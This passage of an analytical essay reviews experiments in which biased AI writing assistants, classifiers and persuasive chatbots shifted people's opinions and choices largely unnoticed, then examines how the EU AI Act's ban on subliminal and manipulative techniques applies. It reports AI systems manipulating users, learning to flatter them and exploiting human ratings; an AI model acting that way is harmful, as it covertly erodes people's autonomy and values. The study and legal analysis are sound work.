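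This test is weak, though. People absorb values from parents and friends without noticing, and could in principle notice later by rereading an old diary. They could discover an opinion picked up from a chatbot in the same way. To treat the chatbot differently, the authors would have to show that its effects are harder to discover in practice.

Their main evidence is an experiment published in 2023. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. According to Buijsman and colleagues, only 10% noticed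 the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it went against it. Most considered the assistant knowledgeable.

In another 2023 study, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked people to classify medical images. Those helped by a biased AI made more errors than those who worked alone, and their errors followed the AI's bias. This group kept making more errors in a second round, after the researchers removed the AI. People who said they trusted the system more also made more mistakes.

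Neither experiment followed people for long. An opinion about social media isn't a core value, and the participants who classified images may just have learned a wrong rule, as they might have from a bad textbook. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that small shifts like these accumulate into inauthentic values over repeated use, but this still needs to be tested in a study lasting months or years. They add that the risk is greatest for people outside the West, because several studies have found that models such as ChatGPT lean towards American norms.

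Later experiments support the short-term effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They did 150 rounds alone, and a slight early bias in their answers soon disappeared. In another 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the rounds where the AI disagreed and almost never where it agreed, and working with the AI made their judgements more biased. They could see every disagreement, but the researchers had described the AI only as an algorithm trained for the task.

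Warnings don't seem to prevent the shift. Scientific American reports that in a newer experiment with biased autocomplete, people again moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, who had also worked on the 2023 experiment, said the researchers warned people before and after, but "nothing helped".

This casts doubt on the hope that disclosure will protect autonomy. Bermúdez can fairly reply that people warned about bias learn there is a danger, but not how it works or how far their own opinions have moved. However, no result here confirms that fuller knowledge would do better. To test this, researchers could show people their opinions from before and after, explain what the assistant had done, and let them reconsider.

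### Why changed values are hard to repair

Buijsman and colleagues think a slow change of values is worse than the single acts that accounts of manipulation usually concentrate on, such as buying something one didn't want. If a system interferes with someone's competence but leaves her values intact, she still has a standard to return to. Switching the system off may be enough to fix the problem, which she is also more likely to notice. After her values have changed, she judges by the new ones, so she may not see anything to repair. If she does, the new values will compete with the old. When many people are affected, it becomes hard to say which values were ever authentic.

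The contrast is overstated. The same paper argues that people often can't tell when an AI system is failing them, so it is odd to rely on introspection to detect lost competence. Switching off the software also doesn't restore a skill that has faded over several years. But the point about standards holds, because a doctor who has lost diagnostic skill can test herself against confirmed diagnoses, while she has no similar standard for what she ought to care about.

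The bookshop experiment suggests that explaining persuasion afterwards may undo little of its effect. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then revealed the whole scheme, including which books had sponsors, and offered the choice again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, between 30% and 39% had kept their book at first, and that share fell by only about five percentage points. The drop was no smaller among shoppers who had been warned at the start. The chatbots may have produced a preference that survived the disclosure, or people may have found a book they were happy to read. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which is the difficulty Buijsman and colleagues describe.

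### Design and the burden on users

Buijsman and colleagues don't expect explanations of AI outputs to solve these problems soon. In the tests they cite, the popular explanation techniques didn't help users accept more correct answers or reject more wrong ones. Buijsman and colleagues prefer to change how people and AI systems work together.

One proposal is to supply the missing failure signals. Software could warn a doctor when a case looks unlike the data the system learned from, or point to facts the system ignores. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids, counts painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a second program could flag prescriptions from vets. But a signal is only useful if people are free to act on it, and doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licence.

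The authors' preferred remedy is to give people work of their own instead of having them catch a machine's mistakes. When consultants edited reports drafted by an AI, the quality of their problem-solving was 23% lower than when they wrote the reports themselves. By contrast, drivers' reactions don't slow down when a car gives them cues through the pedal and steering wheel but leaves the driving to them. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. This worked better than the usual two radiologists and keeps the remaining one in practice, though the AI replaces the other.

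When people and AI must share a task, as in programming, the authors suggest that people regularly practice without the AI, much as pilots keep up their training. The authors know of no evidence yet on whether this works.

To protect values, they propose both "positive friction" (small interruptions that make people stop and reflect) and systems that adapt to each user's values. The second idea is in tension with the rest of Bermúdez's work. A system with enough information about someone's values to respect them also has enough to exploit them, as personality-targeted advertising does. The authors mention concerns about privacy and bias but don't address this one. A system that constantly agrees with people could also discourage them from changing their minds when they have good reason to.

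Sass replied to the paper, putting more weight on showing users how uncertain each AI output is and training them to respond. In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) agree that this would help. But they object that Sass leaves only two options, using less AI or teaching people to cope with it, and places too much of the burden on users.

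Their main example is the self-driving car. Drivers are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, but the car makes mistakes so rarely that they stop paying attention and react more slowly. Even with better training, they would have almost nothing to do. Greater reliability could make this worse by giving them less reason to stay alert. They admit they don't know whether users would tune out warnings of uncertainty in the same way.

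They would rather have designers use the uncertainty themselves. A system could decide clear cases alone and pass doubtful ones to a person, who would then have work worth concentrating on. This depends on the AI estimating its own uncertainty accurately, which the authors describe as an ongoing challenge when discussing Sass's proposal. It would also leave beginners without the easy cases people usually learn from.

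## The definition compared with the enacted law and the Commission's guidelines

Bermúdez and his co-authors wrote the Broad Definition for designers, but four of them also took it to lawmakers while the AI Act was still under negotiation. In *The AI Act needs a practical definition of ‘subliminal techniques’*, Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues (2023) argued that a broader definition could capture problematic manipulation without overburdening regulators or companies. Their opinion article, in circulation by early September 2023, quoted the Council's recital but described the ban as requiring "significant harm", a phrase that appears in the European Parliament's June 2023 version but not in the Council's.

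By then, Parliament had dealt with the narrowness of "subliminal" differently, leaving the word undefined and adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" beside it. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, had wanted lawmakers to remove subliminal techniques from the article. The final Act followed Parliament, so much of the influence that Bermúdez and his co-authors tried to bring under "subliminal" can now fall under the added phrase.

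### The enacted ban

| | Council draft (late 2022) | Enacted Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion | Materially distorts a person's behaviour | Also covers groups; must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and lead to a different decision |
| Harm | Physical or psychological, to that person or another | Significant, to that person, another person or a group |
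| Maximum fine | €30 million or 6% of yearly worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its Guidelines two days later. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding because authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

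The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions for the ban to apply. First, someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy at least one of the three kinds of technique. Third, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distortion, and between the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition.

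The switch to "significant harm" widened the ban to include financial harm, so it can now cover a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. It also narrowed the ban, because bruises or temporary discomfort normally won't be enough. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. That last factor matters for cases like the therapy chatbot that slowly deepens someone's low mood.

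### The recital loses a phrase

The paper's main textual argument for a broad reading relied on the draft recital's phrase "other subliminal techniques". The enacted text, in the European Commission's online copy of *Recital 29*, has "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" instead, and uses "subliminal" only for components such as sounds and images beyond human perception.

The legal case for the Narrow Definition is therefore much stronger than in 2023, and a broad reading, though still possible, is no longer the obvious one. Supporters of the Narrow Definition could add that lawmakers had little reason to list manipulative techniques separately if every influence people fail to understand is subliminal. Opponents can reply that recitals aren't binding, and that the wording of the article itself is still "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", with no mention of stimuli.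 The three categories can also overlap without any of them being redundant.

The enacted recital also makes it easier to classify the guilt trip, which the Broad Definition handled badly. It links influence that people notice but can't resist to manipulative and deceptive techniques instead of subliminal ones. If a chatbot used guilt this way, an authority could treat the technique as manipulative without identifying anything the victim was unaware of.

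The meaning of "subliminal" could still decide some cases because the word "purposefully" in the Act applies to manipulative techniques but not to subliminal ones. The European Commission doesn't require a human to have intended the manipulation. A system can count as purposefully manipulative if it learned manipulation from its training data or learned to exploit the human ratings used to train it. This probably covers chatbots that learn to flatter people, which are a doubtful case under the Broad Definition. But the Commission would exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A company that used this defence might still have to show that its technique wasn't subliminal, although authorities would also consider its precautions when assessing the risk of harm.

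### Informed and autonomous decisions

The idea of material distortion comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under the directive, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Bermúdez and colleagues used this directive to interpret the draft AI Act, but referred to autonomous decisions instead of informed ones. Lawmakers then copied most of the directive's definition into the Act's ban and kept the word "informed".

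The difference matters because people can have all the relevant facts and still not act on their own values. If the baby adverts changed what Zaire wanted even though she understood the targeting, her decision might have been informed but not fully autonomous.

The European Commission has brought back much of the broader idea through interpretation. It describes appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions", and includes forming opinions and beliefs. It also thinks that to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues likewise include understanding the AI's influence in their definition of an informed decision. Both come close to the Broad Definition, which is about whether people know what an influence is doing to them. A court could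 still give more weight to the single word lawmakers chose.

Consumer law also offers a way to prove distortion. Authorities can ask whether a technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets, without proving that it changed a particular person's decision. This would help with evidence like the bookshop experiment, which can't show which shoppers' choices changed. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, so the average person doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The approach works less well when AI tailors its influence to each individual. The Commission then lets authorities examine the effect on specific people, but they again need to know what those people would have done otherwise.

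### Paragraph 65 and the Broad Definition

Paragraph 65 of the Guidelines closely matches the Broad Definition. The European Commission writes that subliminal techniques can influence people who remain unaware "of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on their decisions, values or opinions. Bermúdez and his co-authors listed nearly the same three things in the same order, but referred to an influence attempt rather than influence, and to beliefs rather than opinions.

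Another difference is that the Commission asks whether a technique is capable of influencing behaviour, while the Broad Definition requires it to aim at doing so. The Commission's version better suits systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it.

The resemblance doesn't show that the Commission used the paper. The only footnote to paragraph 65 cites the EU's media directive. The Commission cites academic research on manipulation elsewhere in the same chapter, so the paper's absence is slight evidence against direct borrowing. The wording could have reached the Commission indirectly, since Franklin and colleagues had already adopted the Broad Definition in 2023. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, asked for a wider definition in its response to the consultation on the Guidelines, and mentioned influence on decision-making and opinion.

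The wording has drawn some of the same criticism as the paper's. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the formation of values and opinions a highly subjective test.

Other parts of the Guidelines support a narrower reading. Five of the seven examples of subliminal techniques are hidden stimuli, such as text that flashes by too quickly to read or a quiet message masked by other sounds. The other two are misdirection, which exploits the limits of attention that Bermúdez had written about, and altering people's sense of time to make them impatient or dependent. But the Commission lists personalised persuasion, a leading example in the 2023 paper, under purposefully manipulative techniques rather than subliminal ones, though it adds that the categories can overlap.

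In paragraph 57, the European Commission also calls for a narrow interpretation of all the bans in Article 5, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The first reason would more naturally support a broad interpretation. The second is a better reason for caution, because companies facing such fines should be able to tell what the law forbids. Even so, paragraph 57 doesn't override paragraph 65, which introduces hidden stimuli with the words "in particular" and so treats them as one type of subliminal technique among others.

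### A personalised nudge under the four conditions

Uber's message telling drivers they are $6 short of a $40 target is a useful test of the enacted ban. A ride-hailing company in the EU could train an AI system to predict when each driver is about to log off and to send whatever target is most likely to keep them driving.

The company uses an AI system, which makes it a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If it built the system for its own use, it is also a provider.

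The message probably involves a prohibited kind of technique too. Drivers can read it, but few will know that software tailored its amount and timing to them, so it fits paragraph 65. If a court insisted on a hidden stimulus, the authority could argue instead that the message was purposefully manipulative, because it uses personal data to exploit people's dislike of losses. The company might reply that the figure is accurate, but under consumer law accurate information can still be misleading because of how a company presents it.

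Material distortion is harder to establish. The company's own tests may show that people who receive the message drive for longer, which would be good evidence that it changes decisions. But this wouldn't show that the message appreciably impairs their ability to decide, since some drivers may be glad of the reminder. The authority's best argument would be that drivers can't make an informed decision about stopping if they don't know that the system targets them just when they want to stop. The company could weaken this argument by explaining the system and letting drivers turn the messages off. But warnings did little to help the shoppers in the bookshop experiment, so an explanation might help the company defend itself without giving drivers much protection.

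The outcome would then depend on harm. If the message persuades a driver to take one more fare after four hours at work, significant harm is unlikely. If it regularly reaches people who have been driving for fourteen hours, a serious crash is foreseeable, and the authority can count injuries to passengers and pedestrians as well as to the driver. The company could greatly reduce its legal risk by stopping the messages after a safe number of hours, because the European Commission considers whether a company could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. By contrast, the Guidelines also describe a system that detects tired drivers and alerts them to rest, which falls outside the bans.

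### What the ban leaves out

The harm condition excludes some of the kinds of influence that most worried Bermúdez and his co-authors. An undecided voter who changes her mind because of biased search results hasn't obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm, even if the bias decided the election. The Future of Life Institute had asked lawmakers to add societal harm, which would have covered this case more clearly. In the Guidelines, societal harm appears mainly as something that can add to harm suffered by individuals or groups.

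Denemark, who studies disinformation, criticises the ambiguity of "significant harm". He also objects that the Act has no high-risk category that would subject subliminal systems to checks without banning them. Grady, who thought the ban went too far, had proposed something similar for undisclosed techniques. A high-risk category would suit influence that is worrying but doesn't clearly cause significant harm, and it would make a disputed definition less burdensome for companies.

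Gradual changes in people's values are also hard to fit into the ban. Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to cover distorted preferences as well as behaviour, because each affects the other. The Commission's references to beliefs and opinions partly meet this aim. But an authority would still have to connect the change in values to a decision and then to significant harm, and a person whose values have changed may be happy with her decisions.

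An example in the Guidelines shows that the ban is far from protecting autonomy in general. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The European Commission considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission doesn't specify whether people agreed to the techniques. If they did, the chatbot may be helping them do what they want, but otherwise it could be steering committed smokers against their own values without their knowledge, and the ban still wouldn't apply. By contrast, the Commission's example of a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques does depend on free and informed consent.

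The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark* reports Mark Leiser's argument that the Act is too vague and could fail to cover some dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that online companies use to shape what people think and do. Grady, by contrast, argued that the EU hardly needed new rules for AI, because its media law already prohibited subliminal advertising and its Digital Services Act regulated dark patterns.

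Leiser is right that a trick that costs each customer a few euros would probably fall outside the AI Act. The older laws Grady cites are often a better remedy, since consumer law doesn't require significant harm. But they don't entirely replace the AI Act's ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers in their dealings with businesses, and the rule on dark patterns applies to online platforms. The AI Act can cover a standalone chatbot that encourages someone to hurt himself, even when nobody is trying to sell him anything.

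### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce much of the AI Act. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case on its own facts.

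In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus did change who enforces the ban on manipulation. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. It is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises the largest AI companies' own chatbots and many of the recommender systems and search rankings that the 2023 paper discussed. National authorities still supervise separate businesses that use these systems.

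The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its systems and impose the same fines as national authorities. These powers could make it easier to find out how a system affects people, because companies often hold test results that outsiders lack. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* makes the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act the starting point for assessing systems that are part of very large platforms.

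Lawmakers were much more precise about the new bans than about manipulation. A provider violates the new bans if the system's purpose is to produce the prohibited material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals, the scope of these bans needed a clear definition, but the Act still does not define "subliminal techniques".
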